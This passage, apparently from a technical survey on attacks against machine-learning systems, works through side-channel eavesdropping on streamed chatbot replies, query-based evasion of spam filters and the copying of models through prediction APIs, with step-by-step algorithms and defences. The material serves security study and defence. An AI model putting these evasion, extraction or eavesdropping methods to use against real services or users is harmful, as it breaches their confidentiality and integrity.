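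A rival might open an account with a mail provider and send it thousands of test messages to work out the filter's word weights. This attack is passive on the interference test because it doesn't change the filter. It is active on the contact test because the rival sends messages, and on the input-choice test because the rival chooses their content. It is passive on the protocol test as long as the provider's rules allow such messages.

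An attacker can also have contact with a system without choosing its inputs. A more patient rival, for example, could forward ordinary mail to the account as it arrives and note which folder each message lands in. The rival would learn more slowly this way, because ordinary mail seldom isolates the effect of one word.

| Attack | Interference test | Contact test | Input-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
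| Recording someone's encrypted chatbot traffic | Passive | Passive | Passive |
| Forwarding ordinary mail to a test account | Passive | Active | Passive |
| Composing test messages to find word weights | Passive | Active | Active |
| Sending junk to spoil a filter's retraining | Active | Active | Attacker learns nothing |

### Why evasion is exploratory but not passive

All causative attacks are active under the interference test because they alter the training data, which are part of the system. Exploratory attacks can be passive or active.

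Padding a spam message with harmless words is an exploratory attack, but it isn't passive in Shirey's sense because the spammer isn't trying to learn anything.

The attack is active, though this is less obvious. The filter belongs to a mail service that is supposed to keep spam out of inboxes, and the spammer affected that service's operation by making it deliver spam. One could argue that the spammer affected nothing, because the filter's parameters are unchanged and the program handled the message by its usual rules, but the service still failed for that message. Mansour Bahar and Wazan don't place evasion on this axis, but they describe active attackers as trying to trigger misclassifications, which would include the spammer.

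The passive–active distinction doesn't depend on when an attack happens. Someone who copies a company's training data during training, without changing it, is carrying out a passive attack.

### What a streamed reply gives away

A chatbot's language model generates its reply one token at a time. Most services stream the reply, sending tokens to the user as the model produces them. The connection uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, so somebody who runs a café's wifi or works for the user's internet provider can record the data packets but can't read their contents.

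The packets still have visible sizes. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain that modern TLS ciphers preserve the length of the text and add a constant:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

If each packet holds one token, an eavesdropper who subtracts the constant gets the length of every token in the reply. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues give the example "I need more details about your rash." The space before a word usually belongs to the word's token, so the lengths are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1.

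Several services sent the whole reply so far with each new token, which only adds a subtraction. If m_i is the message that delivers token i, the length of the token is

t_i = |m_i| − |m_(i−1)|

For example, messages of 301, 306, 311 and 319 bytes mean that the last three tokens have 5, 5 and 8 characters.

The timing of packets also carries information. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, trace this to methods that make a model faster on easy text. In one of these, speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The service keeps the draft up to the first token on which the models differ, and drafting restarts from there. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than text the small model gets wrong.

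Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of replies from several releases of OpenAI's GPT-4. They compared easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, with harder ones, such as writing a program that recognises prime numbers. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both, but the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy requests.

### Rebuilding replies from token lengths

Token lengths alone leave a huge number of possible sentences. Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 English nouns with four letters and 905 with five, so a sentence missing only one noun of each length has almost 800,000 possible completions. They used language models to find the likely ones.

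Their program locates the start of a reply in the recorded traffic, extracts the token lengths and cuts the sequence into segments of roughly one sentence. It can find where to cut because a token of length 1 is almost always a punctuation mark. Even the word "a" normally includes a space, which makes its length 2.

One language model then guesses the text of the opening segment from its lengths. Another guesses each later segment from its lengths and the guessed text of the previous segment. For example, if the previous segment seems to be about applying itch cream, the next may be about how often to use it. Each model produces several guesses, and the program keeps the one the model assigns the highest probability.

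Weiss and colleagues trained both models on GPT-4 replies from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Assistants reuse many phrases, especially in their opening sentences, and the attack depends heavily on this repetition. When the researchers trained on ordinary web text instead, the attack's success rate on opening segments fell from about 55% to 5%.

To measure success, they computed a similarity score between the meanings of the true text and the guess, with 1 for a perfect match, and counted anything above 0.5 as having revealed the topic. These are the results on 10,000 replies that the models had not seen in training:

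| | Opening segment | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Topic revealed (score above 0.5) | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Close match (score above 0.9) | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The paper's abstract reports the figures 55% and 29% for "responses", but they apply only to opening segments. The 0.5 threshold is also generous. In one reconstruction counted as a success, the assistant had written that certain foods can help with mental focus and productivity, while the program's version was about weight loss and inflammation. An eavesdropper would have learned that the conversation was about diet but would have mistaken the user's concern.

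The attack was less accurate on recorded network traffic. It revealed the topic of 38% of opening segments from ChatGPT in a browser and 18% from OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs. The figure for Microsoft's Copilot was 41%, even though the attack had been trained only on replies from GPT-4. It fell to 30% when the researchers allowed for tokens that Copilot sends in groups. Weiss and colleagues examined 16 services and marked 11 as vulnerable and three as possibly vulnerable.

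Because UltraChat is public, the eavesdropper in this experiment never has to send the chatbot service anything. The attack is passive on all four tests. Its purpose is to breach confidentiality, but the victim is the person using the model, whereas the victim of model extraction is the model's owner and the victim of membership inference is someone whose data was used in training.

### Recognising one sensitive topic

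McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft gave the eavesdropper the easier goal of recognising when somebody asks about one chosen topic. An internet provider or a government could use this to find people who discuss a forbidden subject. The eavesdropper doesn't need to reconstruct any text, so the attack can work even if the service sends tokens in groups.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" For comparison, they took 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They sent 28 commercial models each money-laundering question 100 times and each Quora question once, and recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart, holding out 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

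Precision and recall measure the quality of such a classifier. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two into one score, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier.

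The best classifier for each model scored from 71% (Amazon's Nova Lite) to 100% (Mistral Large). The paper's text puts 17 of the 28 models above 98%, but its detailed results show only 12. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, a classifier using only sizes scored 100%, while the best one using only timing scored 64%.

Real surveillance is harder because very few conversations are about any one sensitive topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to traffic with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, meaning the eavesdropper would find a fifth of the target conversations without flagging any others.

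This overstates what the test could show. A projected precision of 100% means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test. For several models, the projection falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. One false alarm would account for that drop if the test contained a fifth of the Quora questions, or about 2,343. One false alarm in 2,343 is 4.27 in 10,000, and at 50% recall the classifier finds half a target conversation, on average, for every 10,000 others:

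precision = 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%

A test of that size can't establish that false alarms are rare enough. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the test would probably produce none. But in the projected traffic, a classifier with that false-alarm rate and 20% recall would raise ten false alarms for every correct one. McDonald and Bar Or themselves recommend reading these figures conservatively.

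Because the Quora questions covered all kinds of subjects, it is also unclear whether the classifier could tell money laundering from, say, tax evasion. A real eavesdropper could do better than the researchers, though, because the classifiers improved with more training data and someone who watches the same user for weeks can combine evidence from many conversations.

### The fixes and what they leave exposed

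A service can notice and limit a rival who sends thousands of queries, but eavesdropping leaves no trace in its logs, so the service has to reduce the leak in advance. Weiss and colleagues suggested adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in larger groups, or sending the complete reply at once. Padding and complete replies use more bandwidth, while grouping and complete replies make the user wait.

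Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts language models, responded in March 2024 by adding a string of random length to each streamed token. Later that year, Carlini and Nasr wrote as if all services had patched the length leak. But McDonald and Bar Or still scored 98.6% against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini using packet sizes alone. They began reporting their experiments to the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

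All the results for the 28 models date from before these fixes, and the models themselves are from 2025 or earlier. McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences, on a model that was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding (GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens (GPT-4o mini, hosted by OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
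| Fake packets at random times (GPT-4o mini, hosted by OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups doesn't always help. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% against them, though grouping protected most of the other models tested much better. Adding fake packets doesn't slow the reply, but it typically doubles or triples the traffic.

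McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attack methods. This is plausible when an eavesdropper searches a whole country's traffic, because even a small loss of accuracy then produces many false alarms. It is less reassuring for a person already under suspicion, because the eavesdropper has fewer conversations to sort and can watch for repeated signs.

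Padding leaves packet timing exposed, and over a long reply the random additions partly average out, so the total size still gives a rough idea of the reply's length. None of these defences hides that someone is using a chatbot. Weiss and colleagues began their attack by identifying traffic to and from the service's known internet addresses.

### Timing attacks with and without chosen text

Carlini and Nasr's distinction between "passive" and "active" adversaries is close to the input-choice test. The passive adversary only watches the encrypted traffic between a user and a model. The active adversary also controls part of what the user's device sends to the model, but still can't read the replies.

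In the simplest passive attack, the adversary knows that the user will send one of two prompts, such as a request for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random numbers. The adversary first sends both prompts to the service many times and records the gaps between packets. This gives each prompt a timing signature, which the adversary compares with the user's traffic. Against GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models tested, the adversary guessed correctly 94.7% of the time.

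Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus seemed safer at first because the attack succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, which blurred the timing. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the size of a packet revealed how many tokens it held. After Carlini and Nasr corrected for the grouping, they could tell two prompts apart every time.

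Few eavesdroppers know that a user will send one of two exact prompts. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time after a single message, compared with 50% for guessing. In just under half of cases, they identified which of ten languages a reply was in. Signatures can also go out of date. Against GPT-3.5, the attack dropped to chance level after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

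These attacks are passive only at the eavesdropping stage. Carlini and Nasr's adversary sends the service hundreds of prompts beforehand, and McDonald and Bar Or sent up to 21,716 to each model. This preparation is active by the contact and input-choice tests. However, the service receives these queries from an ordinary customer, and they contain nothing about the victim. Labelling an attack passive or active therefore requires specifying the stage and the target, which may be the service or one user's conversation.

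For the active attack, Carlini and Nasr imagine a company that offers a research tool built on another firm's language model. The user's text is kept private on their device, but the company writes the template that the device adds to the text before contacting the model. The company can make the device send the same private text many times, each time followed by a different request, such as one for a story about a unicorn or the history of the Americas. It then measures how long each reply takes.

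The active attack is more powerful than listening because the company can repeat it. The company prepares a separate classifier for each added request, trained on the timings that different hidden texts would produce, and combines the results. If each timing made the right text twice as likely as a particular alternative, ten independent timings would make it about a thousand times as likely (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Carlini and Nasr report that an active adversary could recover phone numbers and credit card numbers from a user's messages on open-source systems, not just a general topic. They acknowledge that this requires strong assumptions about what the adversary controls.

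The attack doesn't alter the model or its training data, so it is passive by the interference test if "the system" means the model. But it changes what the user's device sends, and Shirey classes a wiretapper who affects the flow of data as active.

Another active use of timing requires no access to the victim's device or network. McDonald and Bar Or summarise a 2024 paper by Xinyao Zheng and others on services that cache prompts, storing work done on earlier prompts for reuse. The reply arrives noticeably faster when a new prompt begins like a stored one or, in some systems, has a similar meaning. An attacker whose requests run on the same machine as other customers' can send guesses and time the replies. A fast reply suggests that somebody has already sent that text.

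Cache probing is active by the contact and input-choice tests, and it may not be entirely passive by the interference test. If the service also caches the attacker's guesses, each probe changes the cache, and the next person to send the same text gets a faster reply.

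## Reverse engineering a linear spam filter by queries

Unlike an eavesdropper, who can only observe existing traffic, a spammer with a test account can choose messages to learn about the filter from how it classifies them. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many such messages a spammer needs. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly.

The spammer doesn't need a copy of the filter. One message that gets through and still sells the product is enough.

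### Cost and the query limit

The spammer starts from the message that makes the best sales pitch, which the filter blocks. Any change makes it a worse advertisement. Lowd and Meek measure the loss with a linear cost function:

cost(x) = Σ c_i |x_i − m_i|

Here m_i is the value of feature i in the preferred message, x_i is its value in the altered version, and c_i measures how much less useful the message becomes when that feature changes by one unit. The product's name would have a high c_i, because an advertisement without it is nearly useless.

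The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts. Adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) is the problem of finding a message at or near that cost by sending queries. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and learns only whether each query is blocked or accepted. Lowd and Meek also assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of values, which they call an idealisation.

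A family of classifiers is "ACRE k-learnable" if some algorithm can always find an accepted message whose cost to the attacker is at most k times the minimum, within a limited number of queries. The limit is polynomial in the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. With 100 features, a polynomial limit of n² allows 10,000 queries, while an exponential limit of 2ⁿ allows about 10³⁰.

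Some classifiers don't meet this standard. Suppose a filter accepts only two messages in the whole space, and the attacker would prefer one but knows only the other. The filter blocks every other query without giving any hint of where the preferred message is, so the attacker can only guess.

### Continuous features

Linear filters are much easier to evade. Suppose a filter measures two features of a message, a and b, and blocks it when 2a + b exceeds 4. The spammer's preferred message is (3, 2), which scores 8, and each unit of change costs 1. The spammer knows that (0, 1) gets through, but doesn't know the weights or the threshold. The algorithm has four steps:

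1. Find a feature that matters. The spammer turns the blocked message into the accepted one, changing one feature at a time and sending a query after each change. Lowering a from 3 to 0 gives (0, 2), which the filter accepts. So a has some weight, and the weight is positive because the higher value was the blocked one. Lowd and Meek call such a pair of messages a sign witness.
2. Locate the boundary by line search. With b fixed at 2, the answer changes somewhere between a = 0 and a = 3. The spammer tries the midpoint, 1.5 (blocked), then 0.75 (accepted), then 1.125 (blocked), and closes in on a = 1. Ten queries narrow the gap to 0.003.
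3. Measure the relative weights. Doubling every weight and the threshold would leave the filter's decisions unchanged, so only ratios matter and the spammer can set the weight of a to 1. Lowering a by one more unit, to 0, puts the message one unit below the threshold. The spammer then raises b until the filter blocks the message, which happens just after b has risen by 2. So b has half the weight of a.
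4. Change the feature with the best effect per unit of cost, which is a. A last line search from (3, 2) finds that lowering a by 2 is enough.

The resulting message, (1, 2), scores exactly 4 and costs 2. Changing b alone would cost 4 and require b to fall to −2, which is impossible if b counts words. Splitting the change between a and b doesn't help either, because each unit of cost always lowers the score by 2 when spent on a but by only 1 when spent on b. If changing a cost 3 per unit and b could be negative, changing b alone would be better, at a total cost of 4 instead of 6.

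Line searches never hit the boundary exactly, so Lowd and Meek prove that the method gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε the attacker chooses. Each further halving of the error takes only about one more query per feature.

### Yes-or-no features

Many spam filters record only whether a word occurs, so an attacker cannot search along a line of intermediate values. Even finding out which words matter can then be infeasible. Suppose three words have weights 3, 5 and 9, and a fourth has weight 0.5. If the threshold is 8, the fourth word matters, because it tips a message containing the first two over the threshold. If the threshold is 10, it never matters, because no combination of the other three adds up to between 9.5 and 10. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a word matters is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

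If every changed word counts equally, the spammer can still find an accepted message with few changes. The algorithm starts from a message the filter accepts and lists every difference from the preferred one. It undoes any single change, or replaces any two changes with one different change, if the filter still accepts the result. When neither move works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

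To see why, suppose the preferred message is 10 points over the threshold and the best solution makes two changes. At least one of them must be worth 5 points or more. Suppose also that the algorithm has stopped at a message with five entirely different changes. Undoing any one of them would put the message back over the threshold, so any four must be worth less than 10 points in total. If we split four of them into two pairs, one pair must be worth less than 5. The algorithm could have replaced that pair with the change worth at least 5, so it would not have stopped. The full proof also covers solutions that share some changes.

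### Attacking filters trained on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tested the second algorithm on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. One was a naive Bayes filter, which sets each word's weight from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which fits all the weights together to separate the two classes. Both used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, but the simulated attacker could change only words from a list. Each word added or disguised counted as one change.

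The researchers ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list:

| Filter | Attacker's word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
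| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The cost never exceeded 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guaranteed factor of 2. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because more of its words had large weights, so a few changes could shift a message's score substantially.

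These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first sign witness, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could usually find one by starting from a different pair of messages.

Every query is an email. Lowd and Meek call the number of queries reasonable, but at one per second, disguising a single message takes two and a half hours with 9,000 queries, three days with 261,000, and 75 days in the worst case. The filter must also stay the same throughout, and they leave open how well the method would work against a filter that retrains often. They designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and say that an attacker who knows the domain could use far fewer queries.

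### Evading a filter without learning its boundary

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to classifiers whose blocked or accepted region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear filter divides the space into two convex halves. For the Berkeley detector that accepts everything within a fixed radius of an average, only the accepted region is convex.

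Suppose the blocked region is convex and the attacker uses Lowd and Meek's linear cost. With two features, the messages with cost at most C form a diamond around the preferred message, and each corner differs from that message in only one feature. With n features there are 2n corners. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity means it also blocks every other message with cost at most C, so the attacker can rule out all these messages with 2n queries.

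In the earlier example, the corners at cost 1.5 are (1.5, 2), (4.5, 2), (3, 0.5) and (3, 3.5). The filter blocks all four, so it blocks every message with a cost of 1.5 or less. At cost 2, the corner (1, 2) gets through. The minimum cost therefore lies between 1.5 and 2, and the spammer can narrow the range by trying costs in between.

The spammer has done this without measuring the weight of b. A filter that blocks when 2a + 0.5b exceeds 3 would have given the same answers to all these queries. Someone who wanted to copy the filter would have to keep querying until the answers ruled out one of the two, but the spammer can stop because both filters accept (1, 2).

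Evasion can take fewer queries than learning the boundary. Learning an arbitrary convex boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, n. The corner search takes about 2n queries for each cost it tries, and each try halves the remaining uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. Nelson and colleagues also give a version that needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method on linear filters. Its queries grow roughly as n√L instead of nL, where L is the number of halvings needed. They call the problem "near-optimal evasion" instead of ACRE because their attacker doesn't reverse-engineer the boundary.

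A polynomial number of queries can still be too large to be practical. When the accepted region is convex, the accepted message closest to the original may lie between the corners of the diamond, where the corner search would miss it. Nelson and colleagues instead use random walks through the accepted region, but the number of queries grows roughly as n⁵, where n is the number of features, which is on the order of ten billion for 100 features.

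The result also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. If the attacker uses straight-line distance instead of the sum of changes, checking a few corners no longer rules out every change of a given size. Nelson and colleagues prove that any method then needs exponentially many queries against some classifiers with a convex blocked region. By their formula, getting within 10% of the smallest change that evades the classifier can take more than 10³⁷ queries with 100 features.

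Real attackers face further obstacles. They may know only some of the features. They also have to send actual emails, so they must write text that produces the feature values they want to test. Queries clustered around the preferred message also make it easier for the provider to guess what the attacker is planning.

### Direct probing and surrogate models with 1,000 queries

An attacker with a limited number of queries can use them to find inputs that get past the classifier or to train a surrogate model. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) compared the two on ten datasets, including spam, network intrusions and mouse movements that distinguish humans from bots. Each attacker had 1,000 queries and then had to produce 2,000 attack inputs.

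The direct method, called Anchor Points, starts from one accepted input and queries random variations on it. The attacker keeps the variations that the classifier accepts, varies them again, and then produces attacks by blending pairs of accepted inputs and adding a small random change. In the reverse-engineering method, the attacker repeatedly picks an accepted input and a blocked one and queries a point near the middle, which is likely to be close to the boundary. The attacker trains a linear surrogate on the classifier's answers and can then test any number of candidates on the surrogate without querying the classifier again.

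When the target was also linear, 97.7% of the direct attacks and 91.2% of the surrogate-based attacks succeeded on average. The gap was widest on the spam data, at 93% and 71%. More queries raised the success rate of the surrogate-based attacks, but on the three datasets where they had done worst, it levelled off at about 85% after around 1,500 queries.

The surrogate didn't have to be accurate, because the attacker only has to learn enough about the classifier to evade it, as Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) explain in *'Security Theater'*. On a dataset of chemical compounds, the surrogate classified only 42% of the original data correctly, yet 99% of the attacks based on it succeeded.

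Another, less flattering explanation is that Sethi and Kantardzic count every accepted input as a successful attack. They don't penalize departures from what the attacker wanted to send or check that the input would still do any harm, so a harmless email that passed a spam filter would count as a success. On the chemical data, the classifier accepted 99% of the direct method's queries, so accepted inputs were easy to find. The success rates therefore can't be compared with Lowd and Meek's results, in which every change to the advertisement counts against the attacker.

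Which method works better also depends on the target. Against one non-linear classifier trained on the spam data, the surrogate-based attack succeeded 84% of the time and direct probing 48%. Against a decision tree, which sorted the same data by a few key features, the rates were 11% and 8%.

A surrogate is most useful when the defender responds to attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated a blacklist that blocks anything close to an attack it has already recorded. On eight of the ten datasets, the blacklist stopped none of the new surrogate-based attacks. It caught more of the direct attacks, which stay close to inputs the attacker has already tried. An attacker can spread direct attacks more widely, but their success rate then falls quickly because the attacker has no surrogate to test them on.

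### Passive or active

Lowd and Meek drew their own passive–active distinction in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005. The paper describes attacks that add legitimate-looking words to spam. An attack is passive if the spammer chooses the words without feedback from the filter, and active if the spammer sends test messages first. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) likewise described active attacks as those that "require feedback to the spammer".

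A passive spammer needed up to 150 extra words to get half of the blocked spam through, while an active spammer, who had feedback from the filter, needed 30. The passive spammer picked words that were common in some public collection of text and rare in spam, and the figure of 150 assumes a lucky choice of collection. Words from Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, where the spammer needed 112, but worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer needed 735. Without feedback, the spammer can't tell which collection to use.

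A spammer who queries the filter is active by the contact and input-choice tests but passive by the interference test, which is probably why Sethi and Kantardzic call probing "non-intrusive". The same is true of the rival who composes test messages to find a filter's word weights. But if the provider retrains on mail sent to the test account, the spammer's queries become training data and may change the filter. The result of the protocol test depends on the provider's terms, which may allow a few test messages but not a quarter of a million.

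Whether the attack is passive or active depends on its stage. Testing candidates on a surrogate is passive by the contact and interference tests, because the provider receives nothing, but sending the finished spam is active by both, as with any evasion.

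## Copying classifiers sold as online services

A customer who pays for every prediction may want to copy the whole model, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer needed only one message that got through. In the mid-2010s, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let users upload data, train a classifier and query it online, and Google and BigML also let owners charge others to use their models. All four services returned a confidence score with each answer. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can use these scores to copy many models very cheaply.

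### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression adds up weighted features, as a linear spam filter does, and then converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and β is the intercept. Anyone can recover t from the confidence by computing its log-odds, ln(confidence/(1 − confidence)). Each answer therefore gives the attacker a linear equation in the unknown weights.

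Suppose a model has weights 2 and −1 and intercept 0.5. The attacker, who knows none of these numbers, sends three queries:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Confidence returned | Log-odds | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The table shortens the confidences. Amazon returned 16 significant digits, which makes the result exact for practical purposes.

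For a model with d features, the attack takes d + 1 queries. Random inputs work as well as carefully chosen ones, so the attacker can pick them all in advance and send them in one batch. On a set of two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues trained themselves, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the model was trained on.

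With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker has to fit them numerically. One query per unknown parameter, or 260 on average, was still enough for a perfect copy. Neural networks took more queries: for a small one with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised agreement to 99.96%.

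### Finding the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of questions, such as whether an object's size is above 40. Each series ends in a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same confidence, so the attacker has no equation to solve. But the confidence often differs from leaf to leaf, so the attacker can use it, together with the label, to identify which leaf an input reached.

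In an example from the paper, the attacker sends an object of size 50 and colour red, then keeps the colour and tries sizes 0 and 100. Both answers carry new tags, so the tree splits on size on each side of 50. The attacker uses binary search to find the splits at 40 and 60, then keeps the size at 50 and varies the colour. Every new tag marks an unexplored leaf, and the attacker repeats the process from there.

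BigML also accepted queries with some features missing. The tree then stopped at the first question about a missing feature and returned the value stored there. An attacker could start with an empty query and fill in one feature at a time, and the feature that changed the answer was the one in the tree's first question. On a tree with 318 leaves, this method reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

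The basic method is less accurate when leaves share tags. A tree trained on a survey of how Americans like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct tags, and the method's copy agreed with it on 92% of test inputs. With incomplete queries, agreement rose to 100%.

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked models hosted by the two companies. Each of these copies matched its target on all tested inputs:

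| Service and model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Artificial data with two features | 278 | 28 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Iris flowers | 644 | 68 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adults' incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
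| BigML, decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The most expensive Amazon attack cost 15 cents. By default, Amazon sorted numeric features into bins before applying the weights, so in three of the four attacks the researchers first had to search for the bin edges. Because Amazon gave each bin an equal share of the training data, the edges also reveal how the training values were distributed.

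Every target was a stand-in that the researchers had trained in their own accounts on public data. They learned much of what they needed to know about the type of model from the services' documentation.

### Rounded confidences and bare labels

A provider can return less information, for example by rounding its confidence scores. If the service in the worked example rounded to two decimal places, the attacker would see 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and would calculate an intercept of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98, which is still nearly the same classifier. Rounding hinders the attacker more when confidences are close to 0 or 1. A point with t = 6 has a confidence of 0.9975, which rounds to 1.00, and the log-odds of 1 are infinite. The attacker can respond by choosing points with confidences closer to 0.5, or by sending extra queries and fitting the weights to all the answers at once.

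In the experiments, rounding confidence scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on attacks against multiclass logistic regression. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding protected decision trees more because it gives more leaves the same tag. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four places severely undermined the attack.

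Suppose the service returns only labels. The three queries now return positive, positive and negative, and infinitely many straight lines would separate the points that way. The attacker can instead use line searches like Lowd and Meek's. The label flips at x₂ = 0.5 between (0, 0) and (0, 1), and at x₁ = 0.25 between (0, 1) and (1, 1). The model's boundary is the line through those two points, x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5. At ten queries per search, the attack takes about 20 queries instead of three. The attacker still can't recover the confidences, because labels determine only the relative sizes of the weights and intercept.

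Tramèr and colleagues also tested adaptive retraining, which works on models without a single straight boundary. The attacker trains a surrogate on some labelled points, queries the points about which the surrogate is least certain, and retrains. The figures below are average numbers of queries, with the share of test inputs on which copy and original agreed:

| Target | With confidences | With labels only |
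|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.2%) |

Carefully selected queries were hardly better than random ones for copying neural networks. The researchers doubted that copying a neural network from the labels it returns would be cheaper than paying the service's fees.

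### What the copy is for

The simplest purpose of copying a model is to avoid fees. Anyone who planned to request more than 1,150 predictions from BigML's credit tree would have saved money by copying it. A provider that recovers its training costs through later charges can also lose money, because a user could upload a huge dataset, have the provider do the expensive training, and copy the model after d + 1 predictions.

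A copy can also expose training data. In a model inversion attack, the attacker searches for the input that a model assigns to some category with the highest confidence. If the model recognises faces and each category is a person, the result can be a recognisable picture of that person. Earlier researchers needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face from a model trained on 40 people, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer. For a single face, copying the model first would have doubled the number of queries.

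An attacker may instead want to fool the original. This was the aim in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, by Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), whose attacker sees only labels and has no large collection of data. Their main target was a neural network for reading handwritten digits, trained and hosted by an online service called MetaMind. The attack went as follows:

1. Collect a few typical inputs. In one version, the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.
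2. Send them to the service and train a surrogate network on the labels it returns.
3. Make a variant of each image by nudging its pixels in the directions that most affect the surrogate's score for that label.
4. Add the variants to the collection and return to step 2. The collection doubles each time, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400.
5. Use the surrogate's parameters to calculate changes that make it misread an image, and send the altered image to the service.

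The surrogate built from the trackpad digits classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's network misclassified 79% of the images altered using it. Starting instead from 150 images in a standard test collection raised these figures to 81% and 84%. With only 800 queries, the same method made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96% and 89% of altered images. These attacks could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, about ten times the 8/255 that researchers often allow, though Papernot and colleagues judged that people could still read the digits.

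A customer who wants to stop paying for the service wants the copy itself, while the other attackers use it to prepare an attack on integrity or privacy. A classification by purpose therefore needs to record what the attacker intends to do with the copy.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

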